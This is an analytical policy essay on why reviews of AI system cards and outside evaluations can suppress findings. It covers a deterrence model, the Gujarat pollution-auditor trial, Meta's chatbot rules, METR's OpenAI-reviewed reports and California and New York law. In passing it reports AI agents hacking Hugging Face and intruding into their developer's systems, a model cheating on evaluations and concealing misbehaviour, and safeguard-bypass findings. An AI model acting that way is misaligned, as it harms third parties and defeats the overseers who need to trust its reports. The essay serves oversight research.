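The chance p is the chance that an omission comes to light multiplied by the chance that someone can then say who made it. If outsiders learn of 30% of omissions but can trace only a fifth of those to a person, p is 6%. A log naming whoever made each deletion might raise the second chance to 90%, which would bring p to 27% even if outsiders learned of no more omissions than before. This is probably the easiest change for a company to make, since most editing software already records names.

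Raising F is difficult in practice. One way is to make an executive personally certify that a document is complete, but if the penalty comes three years later, the reviewer may have moved to another company. If the reviewer expects an even chance of escaping it, F is effectively 50 and the threshold doubles to 0.2. Frightened reviewers may also stop writing down their reasons. If F triples to 300 but p falls from 6% to 1% because people agree on deletions by phone, the expected penalty drops from 6 to 3. A severe penalty could also lead reviewers to publish every unreliable result they have, which would make the important ones harder to find.

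The rule leaves out much of why people act as they do. Some evaluators would refuse to hide a dangerous result whatever the consequences for them. Conscience and professional pride can be added to the rule as a further penalty for omission, K, so that leaving the finding out is worthwhile only when C exceeds p × F + K. With C at 10 and p × F at 5, a K of 6 is enough to get the finding published. The OpenAI employees who emailed top executives about weak monitoring had little obvious to gain, and conscience or professional pride may best explain what they did.

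Loyalty can also discourage disclosure. A reviewer who likes the product team, or believes the company is safer than its rivals, may feel that an embarrassing finding would hurt good people for no purpose. Many reviewers never weigh what they personally stand to gain or lose. Someone who sincerely thinks "in rare cases" is a fair summary of a test result of 7 in 100 isn't considering the chance of being caught, so the threat of punishment does little to prevent the error. A colleague who compares the sentence with the test results could still correct it.

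### Why more reviewers can make a document worse

Companies often respond to a mistake by adding another reviewer. Whether this helps depends on what the reviewers can do. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that five people review a draft one after another, that each can delete an unwelcome finding, and that each keeps it with probability 0.9. If they decide independently, the finding survives with probability

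0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59

All five are fairly tolerant, yet readers lose the finding about two times in five. Now suppose that the draft also contains an error, which each reviewer catches with probability 0.3. At least one of them catches it with probability

1 − 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.83

The same five people are therefore good at removing errors but bad at preserving true, unwelcome findings. A company can keep the benefit and avoid most of the damage by letting all five propose corrections but only one delete findings. The error is then still removed with probability 0.83, and the finding survives with probability 0.9.

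Real reviewers are not independent. If all five would object to exactly the same findings, a finding's probability of survival is 0.9, the same as with one reviewer. Five reviewers who all overlook the same errors also catch no more than one would. The case for separating the powers is therefore strongest when reviewers come from different departments, as companies deliberately arrange, and object to different things.

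It also matters who can delete findings. One product head who deleted half of all unwelcome findings would do more damage than the five tolerant reviewers combined. The power to delete belongs with someone whose C is low and who knows what is dangerous to publish, such as a biosecurity specialist outside the product team.

A company could go further and require two such people to agree on any deletion. If each would delete the finding with probability 0.1, it then stays in 99% of the time. But real hazards also become harder to remove. If each specialist recognises a dangerous laboratory detail with probability 0.9, both recognise it only 81% of the time, so 19% of such details stay in. A fair compromise would let either specialist remove a detail immediately, but restore it unless both agree to the deletion within a few days.

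Adding reviewers suppresses even more findings when authors foresee the cuts. Suppose an evaluator values publishing a finding at 10 and the effort of writing it up and defending it in meetings at 7. With one reviewer who has a 10% chance of deleting the finding, the expected value of writing it up is 9, so the evaluator does. With five such reviewers, it's 5.9, so the evaluator drops the finding. The chance that readers see it then falls from 59% to zero, even though no reviewer has cut anything.

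### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best experimental evidence on incentives of this kind comes from factories. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year trial in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there had been required to hire a private auditor, who visited three times a year, measured the plant's pollution and sent a report to the state regulator.

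An auditor who cheated could in theory lose the right to work. But the plant chose and paid the auditor, and the regulator thought the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking all the required samples, so auditors presumably invented some of their readings. In the rule's terms, F was large on paper, p was tiny, and C was the loss of a client.

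The researchers took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly assigned about half to a new arrangement. Under it, they chose each plant's auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, whatever the report contained. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the measurements on unannounced visits, typically about ten days after the auditor's visit. In the second year, they tied the auditors' pay to accuracy, with the most accurate half receiving 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

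These changes affected all three terms. A plant could no longer dismiss an auditor for an unwelcome report, which lowered C. The repeat visits (back-checks) raised p. F rose in practice because better-paid work gave auditors more to lose and, in the second year, an inaccurate report directly cost them money.

Towards the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated measurements at plants still under the old system. Auditors had reported that 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just under the limit, where they would attract little attention. Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant was complying. The new arrangement cut such false reports by about 80%.

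Plants under the new arrangement also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Duflo and colleagues found the reductions mainly among the dirtiest plants, which the regulator punished most severely. The 0.21 estimate is less certain than the one for honesty, because it depends partly on a few untreated plants with extreme readings. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11, though they thought the extreme readings were genuine. The share of readings within the legal limit hardly changed.

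Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at once, and they reported fewer plants as compliant under the new one. An influx of more honest people can't easily explain this. Character may still have mattered, since auditors under the old arrangement reported about a third as many violations as the back-checks found, when they could presumably have reported almost none.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so they could not tell how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but that comparison was not randomised. The researchers also cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires, in which higher wages reduced corruption only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high. The rule predicts this, because even a large penalty does little to deter people when the chance of being caught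 is close to zero.

An AI company's evaluators work under conditions closer to the old Gujarat system than the new one. The company selects them, pays them and can dismiss them, and no independent body repeats their tests ten days later, as engineering colleges did under the new system. Outside evaluators avoid some of these pressures but still depend on the company for access. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit.

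Employees can still be reliable reviewers. Duflo and colleagues mention research on a single credit-rating agency whose internal surveillance team rated complex securities more accurately than the team closer to the business. Differences between the two teams' ratings predicted later downgrades. Both teams worked for the same company, so their distance from the sale may have mattered more than who employed them.

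A developer could copy much of the Gujarat design without hiring anyone from outside. It could choose the technical reviewer for each evaluation at random, have someone outside the product division set that reviewer's bonus, and have a second team repeat a random fifth of the tests. If repeating a test always revealed any omission and who made it, p would be at least 0.2, twice the threshold in the invented example.

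There are two reasons to expect a weaker effect than in Gujarat. First, a second team can measure the concentration of smoke from a chimney, while graders can reasonably disagree about whether a model's answer was deceptive. Second, the Gujarat regulator had real power. About 10% of the plants had lost their water or electricity at least once in the year before the trial. Nobody would have much to fear from a second team's report that goes only to the product head.

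### Meta's chatbot content rules

Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages, set out what chatbot behaviour the company's staff and contractors should accept. Reuters obtained it in 2025, and Global News carried the story as *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved the rules. One rule permitted a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual".

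Meta confirmed that the document was authentic and removed the passages on romantic roleplay with children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and acknowledged that the company had enforced those policies inconsistently. Meta declined to share the revised version.

If Stone is right that the passages were a mistake, at least three departments approved a text that contradicted the company's policy, and they needed no technical knowledge to notice the contradiction. Three reviewers who each caught 30% of errors would have had about a two in three chance of finding it, but only if each of them read every page. A lawyer with 200 pages to approve may check the section on defamation and trust that a specialist has read the section on children, while the specialist assumes that the lawyer has. If each reviewer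 has only a 5% chance of noticing the problem, the chance that at least one of the three does is 14%.

Reviewers may instead have read the passage and accepted it. The same standards banned describing children under 13 as sexually desirable, so someone had evidently thought about where to draw a line. That fits a deliberate choice somewhat better than an oversight, although a single drafter could have written both rules without anyone else looking closely. Meta has not published the names of the people who approved the section on children or any objections they made, which would probably settle the question.

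Internal messages filed in the New Mexico case show that some of Meta's safety staff objected to plans for companion chatbots, including ones that would play minors in romantic scenarios with adults. In January 2024 Ravi Sinha, head of child safety policy, wrote that he did not believe creating and marketing these was "advisable or defensible", and the global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block them. In March 2024 an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the leaders of the AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision". Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026) carries the Reuters account of the filing.

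The state alleges that Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, drove the rejection of his safety staff's advice, but the evidence is mixed. According to a summary of a February 2024 meeting, he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed". But according to another message from that month, he believed the company should block explicit conversations with at least younger teenagers, and should not let adults use under-18 characters for romance. He apparently agreed with Sinha on the second point. The filing cites none of Zuckerberg's own messages or memos, and Stone accused the state of "cherry-picking".

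The content rules are therefore a fair example of many approvals without an effective check, because the passage passed every one and Meta removed it only after a journalist asked about it. The filing describes a different problem, which is that Meta employees saw the danger in its companion chatbots but could only make recommendations. Meta reportedly rejected their recommendation for parental controls.

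Exposure has had some consequences for Meta. It stopped teenagers from using its AI companions in January 2026, pending a new version. Hay and colleagues reported that in August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million on top of the jury's $375 million, and to stop its chatbots from having romantic or sexualised interactions with children in New Mexico. Meta said it would appeal. WTOP's *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026) compared the combined $942 million with Meta's 2025 profit of about $60 billion. At that rate, Meta earns $942 million in less than six days. Its share price fell by about half a percent when the market opened the day after the ruling, then regained most of the loss.

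The case was mostly about Facebook and Instagram, so the $942 million penalty is not for the chatbot rules alone. Meta, not the staff who approved the rules, owes the money. Unless the company passes some of the penalty on to them through pay or promotion decisions, F for the next reviewer of a 200-page document may be close to zero.

The Meta case also limits the advice about the power to delete, which concerns findings that readers lose when a reviewer cuts them. Striking out a permission instead makes the product more cautious. If each of five reviewers could strike out a dangerous permission and independently did so with probability 0.3, the permission would survive only 17% of the time. So a company could sensibly let any one of its reviewers veto a rule about what a chatbot may do with a child, while letting almost none of them delete test results about the chatbot's behavior.

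## Outside evaluators whose reports the company reviews

A third-party evaluator is an outside organisation that tests models or reviews a company's risk claims. It does not answer to the developer's managers, but it needs the developer's permission to test an unreleased model and often needs confidential information to interpret the results. The developer may provide access and information only if the evaluator agrees to let it review the report before publication. Some of the departments that review the company's own system cards then review the outside report as well.

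METR's test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model, illustrates how an evaluator comes to depend on the developer. METR received an early version of the model on 4 November 2025 and sent OpenAI questions about the model and the company the next day. On 12 November, METR learned that a bug might have affected its results and that it should ideally repeat the tests. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later.

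METR's conclusions relied partly on OpenAI's answers. OpenAI said, for instance, that it had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning, and that it knew of no evidence that would contradict METR's main results. METR published a summary of these assurances and acknowledged that it had not verified them.

METR estimated that over the following six months, OpenAI's models would probably fail at least half the time on programming tasks that take an expert more than 20 hours. The estimate depended partly on how long OpenAI had been using equally capable models internally before releasing them, which METR assumed was 60 days. OpenAI then gave METR confidential information that made it more confident in the 20-hour limit. Readers could not see this information. If it had supported a higher limit, METR would have needed OpenAI's approval to publish a conclusion that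 relied on it.

### OpenAI's approval of METR's posts

OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its June 2026 post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 went through a similar review. In an online discussion of the GPT-5 report, Lucas Sato of METR listed three kinds of material METR had redacted: details and specific wording from the list of assurances, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He said none of the redactions affected METR's conclusions or tone.

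Of the three, the wording of the assurances probably matters most to readers. Suppose OpenAI had written that "the team is not aware of" any training that taught the model to hide its reasoning, and METR had summarized this as "there was no such training". Readers would see a stronger assurance than OpenAI had given, and only METR and OpenAI would know. METR said it considered its summary for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max accurate, but readers cannot check this.

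METR disclosed one material edit, in its October 2025 review of OpenAI's tests on gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone can download and modify. Before releasing the model, OpenAI had tried training it for dangerous uses to find out whether a malicious person could push it past the High threshold. METR (2025) made 17 recommendations about these experiments, and OpenAI said it had adopted nine. OpenAI had limited the recommendations to those it could carry out within 14 business days.

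METR marked six recommendations as urgent and considered only one unresolved, a request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI answered that it used "a holistic process". When METR raised the matter again, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. METR's draft had discussed this by comparing OpenAI's published paper with an earlier version. OpenAI treats the content of unpublished drafts as confidential, so it asked METR to remove the comparison. METR removed it and explained the change in a footnote.

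OpenAI's reason would apply equally to a draft that made the company look good, so this was probably legitimate withholding rather than suppression. OpenAI also approved the rest of the complaint, including the fact that it had kept its thresholds secret. But readers of METR's post know only that the drafts differed, not how, and a comparison of two drafts is often the best evidence of what a company's reviewers changed, as in the dispute over Google's assessment of Bard.

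METR described an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company's reviewers would look for confidential information and would not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR could also publish anything that relied only on what was now public. But in both the GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol posts, METR warned that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information. It wrote that readers should not treat the evaluations as "robust formal oversight".

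METR says it did not change its conclusions, takeaways or tone in either post because of OpenAI's review. OpenAI also approved some embarrassing statements. METR wrote that it had detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any public model it had evaluated with the same software, and that the model concealed misbehaviour. If OpenAI had wanted to use its review to remove bad news, it would probably have removed these statements first.

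This is only weak evidence about how OpenAI would use its veto when it had more to lose. METR concluded that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed a low risk of the kinds it studied and that GPT-5.6 Sol did not reach the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement, so OpenAI had little reason to block either post. It would be much more informative if OpenAI had approved a post in which METR concluded that a model was too dangerous to release. Any post that OpenAI blocked would also be missing from the public record.

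### A report that no company could block

METR obtained better terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May 2026. The report covers the risk that AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might begin to operate without human permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose before METR wrote the public report.

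None of the four had the right to approve the public report. METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date and described this as a notice, not a request for approval. It made minor edits in response, to improve accuracy or add information.

The companies had other ways to influence what readers saw, and METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot "to provide robust accountability". A company could leave silently at any point before it approved the use of its information, so it could withdraw after reading a private report it disliked, and the public would not learn that it had taken part.

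In a hypothetical pilot, six companies take part and three of the private reports are damaging. If each company with a damaging report has a 50% chance of leaving and each of the others has a 10% chance, an average of 1.5 damaging and 2.7 reassuring reports remain. The share of damaging reports falls from 50% to about 36%, even though METR has not edited any of them. No public evidence shows that any company left the real pilot, but its terms make such evidence unlikely to appear.

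The right to leave could also affect METR's dealings with a company that stayed. Until the company had approved its information, METR had a reason to avoid a dispute that might end the company's participation. METR wrote that its need for good working relationships influenced its decision to offer the silent exit, and that it set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions.

METR mentioned only the redactions it considered highly relevant to its conclusions. It removed other details that supported its main claims without marking where they had been. Readers know that some details are missing but can't judge how much they would have added. METR could have published the number of redactions for each company without revealing secrets.

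METR also left out some unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to our core assessment". It linked these omissions to its relationships with the companies, so although a careful author would normally drop such claims, METR may have kept flattering ones that were equally weak, which would be mild self-censorship. This probably did little harm to METR's overall conclusions, which it stands by. It does more harm to readers who want to know which company is safest, especially since METR also tried not to invite salient comparisons between the four companies.

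METR called the pilot's terms "a meaningful improvement" on arrangements in which companies had to approve certain reports. METR's GPT-5.6 Sol post, published the following month, still needed OpenAI's approval.

### When nearly all the evidence is confidential

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI invited two METR employees and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another independent research organisation, to study the agents' behaviour. According to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they took no payment from OpenAI, worked on its premises for six days and used about $400,000 worth of free access to its models.

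OpenAI set the dates of the investigation. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked for an analysis of events between 7 and 13 July only. According to Wijk and colleagues, the official period began on 26 June, though almost everything they reviewed was from 7 July or later. The investigation did not cover the agents' use of unauthorised message boards in training, which had been going on since May, or their continued intrusion into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July.

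The investigators and OpenAI also agreed on seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed in an earlier post on how to investigate such incidents. OpenAI requested the seventh, on whether the benchmark the agents were attempting had contributed to their behaviour. This was a fair question, though the answer could shift some blame away from OpenAI. The agreement excluded three of METR's other topics: whether the incident was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour had arisen in training. It also excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and planned remedies.

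The omission of training was a real loss because it mostly prevented Wijk and colleagues from studying where the agent's motives came from, though they could study the motives themselves. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wanted such investigations to focus on both the motives behind an agent's misbehaviour and how training and deployment had produced them.

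OpenAI could redact any non-public information except a general description of the scope and terms, which it had agreed at the outset to let the investigators publish. A rule like this leaves evaluators plenty to write about when a model is already on sale, because anyone can test it. In this investigation, the evidence was about 1,300 internal transcripts and a copy of the agents' messages. Almost all of it was non-public, so the rule gave OpenAI far more power over what the investigators could publish.

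Wijk and colleagues marked important redactions fairly well. OpenAI allowed them to quote only 30 of the more than 100 extracts from the agents' raw reasoning in their private report, so they paraphrased the rest in curly brackets. They also noted where OpenAI had removed context about how it had trained and used the main model. Readers can therefore see roughly where information is missing and OpenAI's stated reasons for withholding it.

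Their other edits are harder to assess. They wrote that after OpenAI's feedback they had made corrections and changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone. Some of these changes may well have made the report more accurate. But METR had said in its GPT-5.6 Sol post that OpenAI's review did not affect the post's tone, and it could not say the same of this report. Without the earlier draft, readers cannot tell whether a serious finding became less prominent.

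The free access also made the investigators dependent on OpenAI for the model that read most of the evidence, which OpenAI had supplied too. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a short piece of text), and the investigators could not have read them all. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of that model made up about 5% of the agents in the attack. They found that it often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

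OpenAI called the result an "independent report" in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. That is partly fair, because the investigators reached their own conclusions and took no fee, but a reader could easily think it means OpenAI had no control over the text.

### What government testers publish

Government institutes have less reason to fear losing income if they offend a developer, but they also need access to unreleased models. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has tested more than 30 advanced models. UK AISI cites the rigour of its evaluations as a reason developers "continue to work with us", so even a government tester depends to some extent on their cooperation.

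UK AISI says it cannot publish all of its results because they often contain sensitive material, and that it never endorses a particular model as safe. Some of this secrecy is sensible, but it is unclear who decides that a result is sensitive and whether a developer can edit or block the institute's text.

The joint test of OpenAI's o1 by UK AISI and US AISI is one of the better-documented cases. The institutes had access to the model for a limited period and shared their findings with OpenAI before the model's release on 5 December 2024. They published an overview and a longer technical report. Seeing the findings early gave OpenAI a chance to fix problems, but does not imply that OpenAI could change what the institutes published.

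Other results are published in a form that is less useful for checking one company's claims. In December 2025 the institute published a report on AI trends, based on two years of testing. techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) describes the results as aggregated to illustrate high-level trends, but checking a system card requires the results for that model. Sometimes the developer publishes these itself, as OpenAI did when it reported that the institute had jailbroken GPT-5.3-Codex.

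Government funding removes one source of pressure on evaluators, but a government can also block a report for its own reasons. The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps* describes a US exercise in which participants found 139 new ways to get around the safeguards of several AI systems. The organisers completed a report but, according to the article, never published it because of political pressure.

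The table compares these arrangements. METR said in August 2026 that its standard policy is to take no payment from developers for such assessments but to accept free use of their models. The table is based on the assumption that this policy also covered METR's earlier work.

| Arrangement | Who pays | Who may edit | Who may block | What readers learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR on GPT-5, August 2025 | No fee from OpenAI | OpenAI reviewed the text | OpenAI, under a similar approval process to the one for gpt-oss | Three kinds of redaction, listed by a METR employee |
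| METR on gpt-oss-120b, October 2025 | No fee from OpenAI | OpenAI, which requested one material cut | OpenAI, whose approval METR needed | The subject of the cut and OpenAI's reason |
| METR on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | No fee from OpenAI | OpenAI's communications and legal teams | OpenAI, for conclusions that depended on non-public information | OpenAI's right to block, and METR's statement that its conclusions and tone did not change |
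| Frontier Risk Report, May 2026 | No fee from the four companies | Each company could redact or anonymise its own non-public information | No company, but each could leave silently beforehand | The terms, and redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| Hugging Face investigation, August 2026 | No fee, but about $400,000 of free model use from OpenAI | OpenAI could redact, and the investigators changed emphasis and tone after its comments | OpenAI, for any non-public information | The scope, the terms and the important redactions |
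| UK AISI's tests | UK government | Unclear | Unclear | That the institute withholds sensitive results |

### Whether an evaluator should accept these terms

METR argues that developers should be able to share technical secrets with outsiders without having them published, and that developers can reasonably check a draft for accidental disclosures. A developer that expected METR to publish everything would presumably tell it less. METR also wants to try different kinds of evaluation before anyone builds a formal oversight system, which would take longer to negotiate.

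The Hugging Face investigation offers some support for this. Wijk and colleagues first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually provided about 1,300 transcripts. They estimated that the agents in those transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant activity on the main message board. They substantially expanded and revised their report as a result. A hostile evaluator might have had to publish after the first visit.

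OpenAI may not have acted only out of goodwill, though. It issued the third invitation after the investigators wrote in a draft that their data were incomplete. It had an obvious interest in removing that criticism before publication, and the easiest way was to supply the missing transcripts. An evaluator can therefore sometimes get better access by saying bluntly what it lacks, provided it keeps the right to publish the complaint.

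Some readers thought the terms were unacceptable. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* wrote that it "cannot be called an independent report in any sense", because OpenAI could redact the text and withdraw its cooperation. That goes too far, because the investigators published serious findings about OpenAI's agents and were frank about their own limits. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had twice allowed them to return, and a third thought the report was much better than having only the company's version.

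The first commenter's point about future access is harder to answer because, even if OpenAI redacts nothing, the next investigation depends on its goodwill, as does the free use of models. A reader commented below METR's summary of the Frontier Risk Report that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." OpenAI did need a credible outsider after the attack, but it could have chosen another evaluator, whereas METR could only have obtained the transcripts from OpenAI.

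METR largely concedes this. Wijk and colleagues wrote that they knew a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents, and that this influenced their decisions about drafting, editing and redactions. Their choice is much like that of the safety lead who gives up one finding to protect ten future ones. Such a trade may be right for the public in the long run, but it leaves readers of the current report knowing less than the evaluator did.

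Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research organisation, rejects confidentiality as a reason to deny outsiders access. In AI Now Institute's *After OpenAI’s Bots Went Rogue, Watchdogs Were Kept on a Short Leash*, she notes that outsiders can get access to nuclear and aircraft systems even though their makers also care about intellectual property. Her comparison is a good answer to the claim that trade secrets make close inspection impossible, but it does not settle what inspectors may publish afterwards. Even so, the need for secrecy does not explain why the company under examination should decide what counts as secret.

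For now, readers can give more weight to the parts of METR's reports that rely on public models than to those that rely on a developer's private assurances. They can also trust an unfavourable finding somewhat more than a favourable one of similar quality, because it was published after review by a company with a reason to dislike it. For example, METR published criticism of Anthropic's staff survey that Anthropic could have vetoed.

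### What an audit card would add

Staufer and colleagues proposed the audit card as a standard way to disclose the circumstances of an evaluation. The card can be a separate document or a section of an existing report. In it, the evaluators would state who they are, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. They would also justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations.

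Outside evaluators' reports could disclose more. The sample of 20 reports included three by METR and three by the government institutes, and all six, including the joint report on o1, scored zero for disclosing how the evaluators were selected and paid. The few reports that scored higher were by companies describing their own models, and even these mostly gave contractual details about the people who had provided human scores for comparison. METR's notes on independence came later and would presumably score better. The reports were also weak on access, with only seven of the 20 specifying the resources available to the evaluators.

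Existing rules did little to encourage such disclosures. Of the 21 laws, standards and company policies that Staufer and colleagues examined, eight required or recommended reporting on how evaluators were chosen and paid, and two did so for evaluators' access and resources. Some of the ten experts they interviewed said that policymakers had little time for evaluation reports and often read them only for the main points. In the GPT-5.6 Sol post, METR used a footnote to explain OpenAI's legal right to block conclusions. A busy official could easily miss that footnote, whereas a standard card would put the information in a predictable place.

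The Hugging Face report is a useful test of the idea because it already contains most of what a card would include. Readers can learn that OpenAI chose the dates, provided the data and could redact the text, but not which passages changed in emphasis or tone, because the report describes the terms generally and does not include the edits. A card would be more informative if it also listed who could block publication, how many redactions each party made and why, which questions the developer refused, and whether any conclusion or its prominence changed after review. An entry might read, "The company removed 14 passages, nine to protect trade secrets, three because they were dangerous and two for other reasons."

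A complete card can still describe poor terms. Staufer and colleagues would give full marks to an evaluator who openly stated that nobody had reviewed the work and justified this. They acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a card's contents, and that the time needed to fill one in burdens small organisations. The lines about payment and publication rights seem worth the small effort, since an evaluator can copy most of them from its contract.

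A more serious problem is that the company could also edit the card. If the agreement covers everything the evaluator publishes, the company might remove the line disclosing its right to remove material. The evaluator therefore needs to secure the right to publish the agreement's terms before starting work, as METR and Redwood did with OpenAI. Even then, the card would not reveal that a company had read a damaging private report and withdrawn, because a card accompanies a published report. To reveal such withdrawals, evaluators would have to name the participating companies before showing anyone their findings.

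## Rules and procedures meant to make sign-off reliable

Audit cards are voluntary, as were most of the promises companies made about system cards before 2026. Three American states have since made some of those promises legal duties. Other proposals would change who checks or signs a document. No single remedy covers every failure. A publication deadline, for example, does not prevent a company from leaving the worst result out of the document.

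### What California requires at release

California's Senate Bill 53 deals most directly with lateness. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. A system card counts if it contains the required information. A frontier model is one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Deploying it means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

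These definitions would have settled some of the 2025 disputes about timing, if the models were large enough to be covered. Google could not have justified a three-week wait for the Gemini 2.5 Pro card by calling the release a preview. OpenAI could not have left GPT-4.1 without a card merely because it did not consider the model "frontier", since the legal test is computing power. The law was in force when Meta launched Muse Spark in April 2026. A report dated 20 days after launch would have been too late if the model was above the threshold and Meta had published nothing equivalent by launch day, but neither condition has been established.

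The phrase "substantially modified" is a weak point. Large developers (those with more than $500 million in revenue the previous year) must explain in their own safety frameworks how they decide whether a change requires a new report. OpenAI treats its Pro models as existing models with extra computation, so it would largely decide for itself whether GPT-5.4 Pro needed a card.

The law does less to promote candour. Large developers must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of third-party evaluators and the other steps they took to follow their frameworks. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, and the model would have contributed by giving expert help with a weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading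 control. The hypothetical finding that a model falsely reported a check in 7 of 100 trials would probably fall outside this definition.

Even for a catastrophic risk, the law only requires a developer to publish a summary. It does not require the developer to disclose the number of trials, the version tested or the uncertainty of the result. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) calls the law "foundational but limited" and questions whether rules centred on disclosure can adequately address catastrophic risk.

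SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. A California State Assembly analysis lists this exemption among the amendments that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. The final maximum is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it.

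Suppose an executive approves the sentence "The model gives novices no meaningful help" after reading a summary from which someone had deleted a second, more worrying trial. The executive believes the sentence, so it may well have been made in good faith. But the exemption also requires the statement to have been reasonable, which is harder to argue if the company never showed the evaluators the final text. This gives the company a modest reason to show it to them.

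The rules on redaction improve on what companies had promised. In version 2 of its framework, for example, OpenAI did not promise to mark its cuts. Under the rules, a developer may remove only what it must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey another law. It has to describe the kind of material it removed and justify the removal, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the original for five years. However, the duty to mark cuts is weakest during drafting, when reviewers edit. A sentence that a communications reviewer deletes from a draft is probably not a redaction, because the developer is only required to provide a summary.

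The law makes it harder to change safety frameworks silently. A large developer must publish any material modification within 30 days, with a justification. Google DeepMind, for instance, would have had to justify replacing "2x" with vaguer wording in its threshold for AI research. But a sentence saying that it had "sharpened" its thresholds might have been enough, so the itemised lists of changes that Zhu proposed would still tell readers more.

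### Protection for employees who object

SB 53 also protects employees who report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. A developer may not retaliate against them or use a contract to stop them from reporting. For example, OpenAI could not now use one of its old non-disparagement agreements to keep an evaluator from telling the attorney general about a falsified system card. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

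The whistleblower protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a communications officer who saw someone delete a number might not qualify. It covers reports to government authorities and to certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. Other California law protects some of the people it excludes.

Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, give the person who made a report monthly updates, and share reports with officers and directors at least once a quarter. An officer accused of wrongdoing does not receive the report about it. The channel could help the board discover that executives bypassed a review, but it is too slow for a dispute over wording just before a launch, because a report made the day after a quarterly briefing might not reach the directors for three months.

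### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nearly matches California's law in its rules on reports at release, false statements and redactions, but it requires developers to describe their frameworks "in detail", a phrase the California law lacks. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will carry out the law.

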